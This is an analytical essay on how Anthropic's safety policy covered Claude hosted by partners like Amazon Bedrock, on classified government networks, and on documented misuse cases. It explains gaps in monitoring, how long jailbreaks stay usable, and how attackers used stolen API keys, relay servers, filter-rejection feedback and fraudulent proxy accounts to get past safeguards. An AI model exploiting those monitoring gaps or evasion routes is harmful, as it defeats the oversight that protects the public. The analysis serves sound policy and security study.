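If Amazon did not screen the training data that customers uploaded for Claude 3 Haiku, its fine-tuning service probably did not meet Anthropic's safety framework. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that any automated fine-tuning service should filter training data for harmful material and check that the finished model had kept its safety training. Anthropic kept both requirements in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite in 2026. Anthropic did not specify in either version who should filter the data when another company ran the service.

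Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. All its models had ASL-2 safeguards until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards against misuse if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them, or if Anthropic cannot rule this out.

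### The 2023 policy relied on partners' contracts

Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, 2023, nine days before Bedrock opened. In it, Anthropic accepted responsibility for making distribution partners follow its safety protocols. The policy explicitly required Anthropic's contracts, at every safety level, to hold each partner's use of Claude to the "same or similar safety measures" as Anthropic's own to address catastrophic risks.

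The wording left some doubt about whose behaviour it covered. Use of Claude by Amazon's own staff is clearly "the partner's use", but use by a bank that gets Claude through Amazon might not be. Anthropic probably meant to include resale, since it also referred to partners "using or licensing" its systems.

Anthropic stated in the same policy that its distribution partners already ran a classifier on prompts and answers. A year later, AWS said publicly only that it "may" run classifiers. Both statements could be true, since companies often avoid firm commitments in public terms. But a customer reading the AWS page would not have learned that Anthropic was relying on those classifiers to meet its own policy.

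For future ASL-3 models, Anthropic also wanted prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days. Where applicable, the customer could keep them, for example in its own cloud account. This would have suited Bedrock, which stored no traffic itself but let customers keep logs. The logs would have helped an honest company find out what an intruder had done with its stolen credentials, but they would have been much less useful against a dishonest customer, who would have controlled them.

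### In 2024 Anthropic switched to documentation

Under version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria before deploying a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Six of them dealt with the safeguards themselves:

- Anthropic had to map out how someone could misuse the model catastrophically.
- It had to build several layers of defence.
- Expert attackers, known as red-teamers, had to test those defences.
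- Anthropic had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.
- It had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, and review that evidence regularly.
- If it gave "trusted users" a version with fewer safeguards, other controls had to provide equivalent assurance.

The last criterion, on third-party environments, required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even where a partner had different safeguards. Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2.

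In one respect this was more demanding than the 2023 rule, which a partner could have met by installing similar software and running it badly. The new criteria were about results, so the partner could choose its own filters and monitoring as long as misuse stayed hard enough. If Anthropic could not show that a model met the criteria, it had to restrict deployment.

But the evidence could consist largely of plans. Anthropic had to record its case in a Safeguards Report, which it defined as covering the "design and planned implementation" of safeguards and evidence of their expected effectiveness. A report could therefore include a convincing plan for fixing jailbreaks on Bedrock without showing that Amazon installed the fixes on time.

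Anthropic also dropped the requirement that contracts bind partners to similar measures. Instead, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, reviewed major deployment contracts for consistency with it. The 30-day storage rule became "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic said in its changelog that it wanted less prescriptive safeguard requirements so that it could adapt them as it learned more, but did not mention the change to partners' contracts there.

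The new rule initially applied to no deployed model, because it belonged to the ASL-3 standard and every Claude model was still at ASL-2. The ASL-2 standard in version 2.2 had no equivalent rule. Under that standard, Anthropic promised to enforce its usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests and use automated detection, which presumably applied to Claude wherever it ran, but it no longer explicitly promised that partners would match its safeguards. This omission still mattered after May 2025, because less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

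| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 model on a partner's platform | Explicit: contracts bind partners to similar measures | Implied: general duties, plus review of major contracts |
| ASL-3 model on a partner's platform | Explicit: the same contract rule, plus 30 days of storage | Explicit: Anthropic documents how the model meets the criteria |
| Fine-tuned ASL-2 model | Explicit: filter the data and test the model | Explicit: filter the data and test the model |
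| Fine-tuned ASL-3 model | Explicit: red-team the fine-tuning service too | Implied: the general red-teaming rule, with a warning about fine-tuning |

The warning in the last row comes from a footnote, where Anthropic noted that it might be "difficult or impossible" for an ASL-3 model to pass red-teaming if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. Anthropic had given much the same warning in 2023, before most of the early fine-tuning attacks were public.

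Anthropic also considered fine-tuning when deciding which safety level a model needed. It had to test models without their safety training and fine-tune them to refuse as little as possible. It also left a margin in case someone later made the model more dangerous through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. This was sensible because it avoided rating a model as safe based on refusals that a customer could remove for less than a dollar. It is unclear whether "our own finetuning products" included a service that Amazon ran.

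### What protected Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to CBRN weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not established that the model needed these safeguards.

Anthropic designed the safeguards narrowly, to stop extended help with CBRN weapons, particularly help obtained through universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. The real-time classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Requests to find flaws in network software were outside their scope on every platform, including Anthropic's own. Under the 2023 policy, red-teaming of ASL-3 models had to cover cyberattacks, but by May 2025 Anthropic listed them as a risk to keep assessing, with no set threshold or required safeguards.

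To build the classifiers, Anthropic wrote out which uses it prohibited, which were clearly acceptable, and which were acceptable but related to the threat. It then had a model generate examples of each and trained other language models on those examples to check prompts and answers.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the best evidence for this approach, a public challenge on an earlier version. Participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the version it deployed might be weaker because it used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer harmless requests.

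The other safeguards were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Offline monitoring used more powerful classifiers that could take longer over each exchange. A bug bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic manually vetted organisations whose work the classifiers would block, such as legitimate researchers, and could exempt them.

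When Anthropic found a jailbreak, it could have a model write many variations of it and train the classifiers on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

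From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That prediction depends on how quickly each platform gets the fix. Suppose a new jailbreak appears every 20 days and Anthropic fixes its own systems in two days, so that a jailbreak works there on 10% of days. If a host needs three more days to install the new classifier, a jailbreak works on the host's platform on 25% of days. Anthropic did not publish separate figures for hosts.

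### Four bullet points on partners' platforms

Anthropic was selling Claude through Bedrock and Vertex AI, but it named neither in the two ASL-3 reports. Its public explanation of how the safeguards worked on other companies' platforms is four bullet points in a summary table. In the longer report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic said it had documented the evidence internally and would not share it "for confidentiality reasons".

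In the first bullet point, Anthropic claimed that the real-time classifiers were consistent across environments. This is plausible, since Anthropic can package classifiers with a model, but hosts may not all have installed new versions at the same time.

Anthropic also claimed that access controls were uniform. It may have meant that it applied the same vetting before exempting any customer from the classifiers. But its argument that criminals were unlikely to exploit these exemptions relied on monitoring exempt customers afterward as well as vetting them. If Anthropic exempted a customer on Bedrock, only Amazon could monitor that customer. With no stored text, the customer would have faced fewer filters and almost no later checks.

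The third bullet point was that the bug bounty and the search for jailbreaks on public forums did not depend on the platform. This is largely right. Someone who reports a jailbreak on Anthropic's API also helps protect Bedrock if Amazon installs the fix. But neither method would find an attacker who discovered a jailbreak, told nobody and used it only through a host.

Offline monitoring is meant to find that attacker, and Anthropic's public claim about it was the vaguest. Anthropic said it had offline monitoring and rapid response in all environments, "with some technical implementation differences". Elsewhere in the report, it acknowledged that retention and privacy limits applied to its monitoring. Those limits were severe on Bedrock, which stored nothing to search under its published 2024 rules. Google's published logging rules did not cover Claude.

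The claim could still have been true. Amazon could have run a slower classifier just after each answer and kept only the score, though scores alone would not show staff how a new jailbreak worked. It could also have had private arrangements that its public pages left out. The phrase "technical implementation differences" could cover anything from a different database to the loss of most of the safeguard.

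How much this mattered for biological weapons depends on how useful a successful jailbreak is. In a preliminary trial, Anthropic had 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience try to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The group of eight with a jailbroken Claude did no better than the eight with only internet search, while the eight with an unprotected model did much better than both. If most jailbreaks damage the model's answers this badly, a host that runs the real-time classifiers provides much of the protection even without stored text. But eight people per group is a very small sample, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

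Anthropic was more specific about how partners had to protect the model's weights. It required "equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. It could have published a similar list of requirements for preventing misuse, such as storing flagged prompts or installing classifier updates within a set number of days.

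Anthropic did promise further internal checks, including an inventory of deployed models and tests of whether its safeguards performed consistently across products. The Responsible Scaling Officer would review the safeguards before Anthropic put a model on a new kind of product or offered fine-tuning. If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its safety case, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. These commitments are useful, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic learns of the problem, which might take a long time on a partner's platform.

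### OpenAI's framework and the problem of assurance

OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18, 2023, to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. It released a revised version in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it argued that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place" and promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing severe risks.

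AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate". One objection was that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also said that the safeguards listed in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework*, including those against malicious users, were illustrative.

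That objection is especially strong for Azure, where Microsoft ran its own safeguards for OpenAI's models. No one could judge whether those safeguards were good enough without knowing how much protection OpenAI required. Without a stated level of assurance, OpenAI could accept almost any reasonable effort by Microsoft as sufficient.

Anthropic's standard was more specific but had a milder form of the same problem. A model with ASL-3 safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this in several ways, and chose to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a CBRN weapon. It reasonably argued that nobody could yet put a reliable number on the risk. But without such a number, Anthropic both interpreted the standard and decided whether its partners met it.

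### Is unpublished documentation enough?

Relying on internal documentation is defensible. A public description of the weakest platform would help attackers choose a target, and Anthropic's agreements with cloud companies may contain real commercial secrets. Writing down the case for the safeguards also forces somebody at the company to notice gaps. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve each Safeguards Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Some employees could see a lightly redacted version of the report, and any employee could report a violation anonymously.

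Anthropic had also shown some willingness to admit mistakes. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of capability tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. None of the problems it listed concerned partners' platforms. That could mean the platforms had no problems, or that Anthropic was better at checking its own staff's work than at checking those platforms.

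Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a document about Amazon Bedrock without judging whether anyone would notice misuse there, so outsiders had little chance of finding out. The people who approved the document also had a commercial reason to keep selling Claude on Bedrock.

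Researchers could check some of Anthropic's claims without the document. With Anthropic's permission, they could send the same test prompts through its API, Bedrock and Vertex AI and compare how many the classifiers blocked on each. They could repeat the test after Anthropic fixed a jailbreak and measure how long the fix took to reach each host. Offline monitoring is much harder to test this way, because a host that takes no action against a suspicious account may have missed the misuse, or may have noticed it and decided to keep watching.

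Internal documentation was therefore a reasonable basis for Anthropic's own decisions, but it gave the public little reason to trust the monitoring on partners' platforms. Anthropic could have improved this without helping attackers much by listing, for each host, whether anyone stored prompts, who could read them, and how quickly the host had to install new classifiers. Amazon and Microsoft already published much of the storage information on their own websites, so confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving it out.

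## Models enter government and classified networks, 2024–2025

In mid-2024, Anthropic began offering Claude to US intelligence agencies through Amazon. By the end of 2025, the US military was using a special version of Claude on networks with no connection to the public internet, and the Pentagon had signed agreements with four American developers. Commercial customers had wanted to keep their prompts confidential from developers. Government customers also had secrecy rules, and some had legal authority to do things that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited.

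### From government clouds to classified networks

The first models Anthropic offered for government use were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the two less capable models in the Claude 3 family. They were available in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, and in a separate AWS marketplace for intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credited Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to Amazon.

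FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5 apply to unclassified data, while Impact Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI's models were available for unclassified work through Azure Government, where Microsoft left much of the misuse detection to the customer.

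Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Palantir built Claude into software that its customers used on classified networks, where it helped them process large amounts of complex data, according to Anthropic. The model ran on Amazon's cloud, so both Palantir and Amazon stood between Anthropic and the analysts using it.

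In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic had fine-tuned for national security work and that could analyse Top Secret documents. Anthropic did not announce it until June. Anthropic's chief executive claimed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. He was comparing developers, so his claim may leave out models that a host such as Microsoft had installed itself.

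Anthropic and the GSA announced another agreement in August 2025. The court described it as offering Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the judiciary, but two months earlier Anthropic had said that only people working in classified environments could use Claude Gov. It is unclear whether civilian staff were to get the same models or a different product with a similar name.

### Agreements worth up to $200 million each

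OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it reworded its policy, according to The American Bazaar (2025). In June 2025 it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought together its existing work with customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). OpenAI offered agencies its most capable models and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security.

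OpenAI's first partner under the programme was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which agreed to spend up to $200 million on prototypes. The Pentagon said the work would cover both "warfighting" and office tasks, but OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "warfighting". OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons. A model that helps plan an attack might count as a warfighting tool without being a weapon, so whether the policy allowed that use depended on who interpreted it.

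On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The developers were to build "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

An agreement's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it. The Pentagon first committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI, less than 1% of the ceiling, for work through July 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Anthropic's two-year agreement began with identifying possible uses, and the company was to design a prototype later. The awards are therefore weak evidence of how much the military was using these models. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*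 cited press reports that Claude was still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

### Claude Gov refuses less

Anthropic advertised in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and were better at interpreting intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. In its 2026 complaint, the company said Claude Gov was also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis that Anthropic would not allow from civilians.

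This makes sense for the intended users, because intelligence analysts routinely read classified documents. A public chatbot might reasonably refuse to work on a document marked Top Secret, because the user has probably obtained it illegally.

Anthropic did not say how much it had weakened Claude Gov's refusals or on which subjects. It said the model had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models but published no results with the announcement. Anthropic normally reports safety tests of a new public model in a document called a system card. The announcement did not mention one for Claude Gov, so readers could not tell whether the model still refused, for example, to help make a biological weapon.

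It is also unclear how Anthropic's safety framework applied to Claude Gov, because the announcement did not give the model's AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic had to document how it would quickly find and fix jailbreaks on a network it could not see, but only if the model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's rules for government contracts suggest that the model was at ASL-2. The company said in 2024 that agencies could get exceptions to its usage policy only for ASL-2 models, and that statement was still on its website in March 2026. But the Pentagon's contract could have followed different rules, or the statement could have been out of date.

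### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic announced the exceptions when it brought Claude to the government marketplaces in 2024. "Carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

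Anthropic decided which agencies qualified. According to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), it considered whether the model suited the proposed task, what the law allowed the agency to do, and the agency's safeguards against misuse and mistakes. It also considered how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faced and whether the agency would keep talking to Anthropic. Anthropic could relax a restriction if the contract and the safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

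The Pentagon eventually obtained broader permissions than Anthropic had announced. The table compares the 2024 exceptions with the terms the court found were in force in January 2026.

| Use | Exceptions announced in 2024 | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed if legally authorised | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Not among the exceptions | Some kinds allowed |
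| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations forbidden | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Not among the exceptions | Forbidden |

The most striking difference is on cyber operations. In March 2026 Anthropic's public page still listed "malicious cyber operations" among the uses that remained forbidden for government customers. Anthropic may not consider lawful government operations malicious, or the page may describe only the usual exceptions. Either way, a reader of the page could easily have underestimated what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude.

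The two remaining prohibitions may also have been less explicit than they later sounded. In its March 2026 order, the court quoted testimony that the government terms had contained "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This suggests the terms ruled out these uses without necessarily naming them. General wording would have left room to argue about borderline cases, such as software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

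Anthropic judged whether an agency deserved an exception, but it could not check for itself whether the agency then kept to the terms. It looked for agencies that were willing to keep talking to it, and this mattered a great deal because conversations with the agency or the contractor were among its few ways to learn how people were using Claude.

### How isolation changes each safeguard

Defence contractors operated the classified clouds that served Claude. Some military networks are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. This isolation protects against some of the people Anthropic worries about most. A criminal who buys a stolen access key, for example, cannot use it to reach an air-gapped model over the internet. Authorised users have also been security vetted.

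Isolation protects much less against an authorised user who breaks the rules, or an agency that uses the model in a way the contract forbids. Each of the other safeguards also works differently when the developer is outside the network.

Anthropic could not read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring tool recorded, so someone inside the government or at the contractor would have had to review them and investigate. Even then, the reviewer might not learn much from a score, because analysts who study terrorism or cyberattacks will write many alarming prompts in their ordinary work. A supervisor would need to know the analyst's assignment to tell which prompts were out of place.

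Changes to classified systems take much longer than the hours or days Anthropic needed to update its public classifiers, because new software has to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who studies overreliance on machines, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

Claude Gov's monitoring tool could not block anything, so to stop a jailbreak Anthropic would have had to retrain the model and wait for the customer to install the replacement. If, hypothetically, somebody found a new jailbreak every 20 days and each replacement took 90 days, at least one jailbreak would work on the network at all times after the first discovery. Vetted users may have little reason to look for jailbreaks, but this delay means that Anthropic's plan for rapid fixes does not carry over to an isolated network.

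The slow process benefits the Pentagon, which can test a model before installing it, as Anthropic pointed out in a court filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Testing might uncover dangerous answers or unreliable behaviour, but it cannot show how people will use the model afterwards.

Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified projects. Cleared employees could help an agency set up the model, work out why it gave a strange answer, or carry out classified tests. In its complaint, Anthropic said that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

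However, a clearance does not give a company the right to monitor its customer's use. Anthropic had a clearance but could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Cleared staff can replace some of the missing monitoring only if the customer lets them see the logs.

The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon. If an analyst used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the contractor or the department would have had to recognise the breach and tell Anthropic. Anthropic could then have complained, or perhaps ended the contract or withheld newer models, but it could not have suspended the analyst's account. On the commercial version of Bedrock, it could require Amazon to cut off a customer.

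An honest agency could enforce the policy better than Anthropic could from a distance, because it knows who its users are and what they are supposed to do. But if the agency's leaders approved a forbidden use, the staff responsible for enforcement would be working for those same leaders.

### Who should be able to check

The government has good reasons to keep developers from seeing its prompts. A question about a particular general or weapons site can reveal what an agency knows, what it is looking for, and sometimes how it got its information. If a software company reviewed the question, it could leak from there too. Officers also need to know that a supplier cannot switch off a tool during an operation.

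There is also a democratic argument: elected leaders and their appointees make military decisions under laws that Congress writes, and inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts can investigate abuses. Anthropic's executives have no comparable public mandate, and Amodei accepted in his 2026 statement that the department makes military decisions. In 2025, law enforcement agencies already felt stifled by the company's limits on surveillance, according to a Semafor report covered in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

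Critics worry that secrecy makes the remaining limits impossible to check. Peter Asaro, a scholar who campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed Scientific American to reports that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produced long lists of targets for people to approve. Such systems can automate most of the work of choosing whom to attack while leaving the final decision to a person. The magazine asked whether Claude might be doing something similar inside Palantir's software, without anyone at Anthropic being able to tell analysis from targeting.

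Asaro's comparison shows why a ban on fully autonomous weapons is hard to verify from outside, though it does not show that the military used Claude this way. Anthropic would have to know what the model produced, how long a person spent reviewing it, and whether that person ever rejected a recommendation. It could not learn this from the risk scores, even if it could read them.

Legal oversight may not answer these questions either, because an inspector general who checks whether an operation was lawful has no obvious reason to check whether it complied with a software company's contract. This became a central problem in 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions.

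Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep prompts from Anthropic than to have no independent check. Agencies could let a cleared inspector from outside the chain of command read the risk scores and a sample of prompts, then publish the number of breaches without describing the operations. The inspector would still depend on the agency for complete logs, and the public would need to know which uses the contract prohibited.

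## Misuse through cloud accounts and who detected it, 2024–2026

Outsiders know more about misuse of commercial cloud accounts than about misuse on classified networks, because security companies, hosts and developers have published some of the cases they found. Many of these cases began with a stolen API key, a code that a customer's software sends with each request to prove which account it is using. In the largest cases, the culprits also opened thousands of accounts under false identities.

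A customer whose key was stolen will usually help an investigator, but if the account is fake, warning the account holder only alerts the culprit.

### Stolen credentials on Amazon Bedrock

*LLMjacking*, a May 2024 report by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes intruders who broke in through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They stole the victim's cloud credentials and tried them on ten hosted model services. Their targets included Claude, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers looking to sell on private info*. An intruder could sell access to the models while the victim paid for their use.

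At first, the attackers used models that the victim had already enabled. Later in 2024, Sysdig found them using stolen credentials to enable more. It estimated that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day if the attackers chose an expensive model such as Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on July 11 alone, according to CyberInsider.

Some attackers wanted free access for themselves, while others sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people an AI service had banned. A stolen cloud account can therefore let someone get around a developer's ban.

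Krebs on Security (2024) reported in October that criminals were using stolen cloud accounts to run sexual chatbots, some of which role-played child sexual exploitation and rape. The criminals used jailbreaks to get past the filters. Researchers at Permiso, a security company, said attacks on services like Bedrock had increased markedly over the previous six months.

Sysdig and Permiso sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when the threat looks large. They also learn mainly about the systems they happen to study. Their reports are good evidence that these thefts happened and that some were large, but weak evidence of how common they were.

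A customer would probably notice a $100,000 bill. But an intruder who wanted help breaking into one company might need only a few hundred prompts, which could cost too little for anyone to question.

In a case Sysdig investigated, an intruder checked whether the victim was logging model use before running several models on Bedrock, Techzine reported in February 2026. The intruder had found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained wider access to the victim's systems, using 19 AWS identities along the way.

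Bedrock leaves this logging off unless the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. When AWS suspects abuse, it sends the customer a report with a small sample of prompt ID numbers. AWS asks the customer to reply within 24 hours, look for unauthorised access, examine the logs "if enabled" and report back.

This process can work well when someone has stolen an honest customer's credentials, because the customer can replace them and lock the intruder out. But if the customer had logging off and AWS had stored no text, the ID numbers would not lead to any readable text, and neither company could tell whether the intruder had asked for sexual stories or working malware.

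### Storm-2139 and Azure OpenAI

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited content on Azure OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Microsoft found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It did not know how the thieves had obtained all of them, but said that customers sometimes leave keys in published code.

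The group behind the scheme built an application called de3u that let people request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing code. Each request went to the group's relay server, which passed it to Azure with a key stolen from a paying customer. Azure treated the request as that customer's and returned the image through the same server. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

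De3u also showed users when Azure's filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleged that this feedback, together with the stolen access, helped the group find ways around the filters. Azure's fine-tuning error messages can help attackers similarly.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and says some members wrote tools, others supplied them to customers at different prices, and the customers used them to make images. CyberScoop reported that the group sold access to buyers overseas.

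In this case, Microsoft, the host, caught the misuse. It was the company best placed to do so because it kept the prompts and images, and OpenAI received none of them. Microsoft does not say in the complaint whether a classifier, an employee or a customer who noticed unusual charges alerted it. It also does not say when the misuse began, so we cannot tell how long detection took. It filed the lawsuit about five months after the discovery, but it may have disabled the stolen keys much earlier.

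According to the complaint, Microsoft identified three people who had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made any prohibited content. A classifier that looks only for harmful prompts and images would not have flagged them, so Microsoft probably found them by tracing the stolen keys or the group's servers.

The scheme also extended beyond Azure. Microsoft said that one defendant had adapted the relay software for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had versions of the software for several companies' AI services. Microsoft could examine its own records of the group's activity, but it would have needed help from the other companies to find out how much misuse those companies had missed.

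Microsoft's complaint contains allegations, not court findings, and the company had an interest in presenting Azure as well protected and the defendants as sophisticated. But the complaint is more useful than an anonymous case study because it gives dates, names and technical details that the defendants could challenge.

### Copying Claude through proxy accounts

The largest publicly reported campaigns involved distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors secretly distil Claude, which it does not sell in China.

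In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

The three developers got access through proxy services, which resell Claude to people who cannot buy it directly. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and cloud companies' platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When one account was banned, another replaced it.

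A single prompt from these campaigns could look harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaigns.

Anthropic identified those responsible from IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent synchronized requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but did not say how long the copying had gone on by then.

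Anthropic also did not say how many of the 16 million exchanges went through cloud platforms, or how it knew about the ones that did. It could have seen exchanges in Microsoft Foundry, where it runs Claude itself. It could not read prompts on Bedrock, so it probably relied on Amazon or on evidence about the proxy services that it had gathered elsewhere. Any estimate of copying on Bedrock would therefore be less reliable than a count from Anthropic's own API.

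Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, after tracking campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table shows the five for which its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a total.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
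| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than nine times the February figure for all three developers. Copying probably increased, but Anthropic had also improved its classifiers and was looking harder, so some of the growth may be copying it would previously have missed.

When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A host that finds one bad account may therefore have found a small part of a network that several companies share.

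Some of the traffic was hard to recognise because it came from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using its model, but over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Anthropic competes with all these developers, and in February it cited the campaigns in arguing for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Outsiders cannot confirm who was behind the accounts without seeing Anthropic's records. Its request counts are probably more reliable than its attributions, because it can count requests directly but has to infer who sent them.

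### Stolen keys that worked for weeks

Anthropic also described hackers who used stolen keys to run Claude during attacks on other organisations. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took AI keys from several victims. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, and their targets in that time included a French retail chain.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using only stolen keys. The hacker built a scanner that searched published software packages for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. A relay then switched between the working keys, so the hacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

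A stolen key gives an attacker free computing and something to resell. It also hides the attacker's identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

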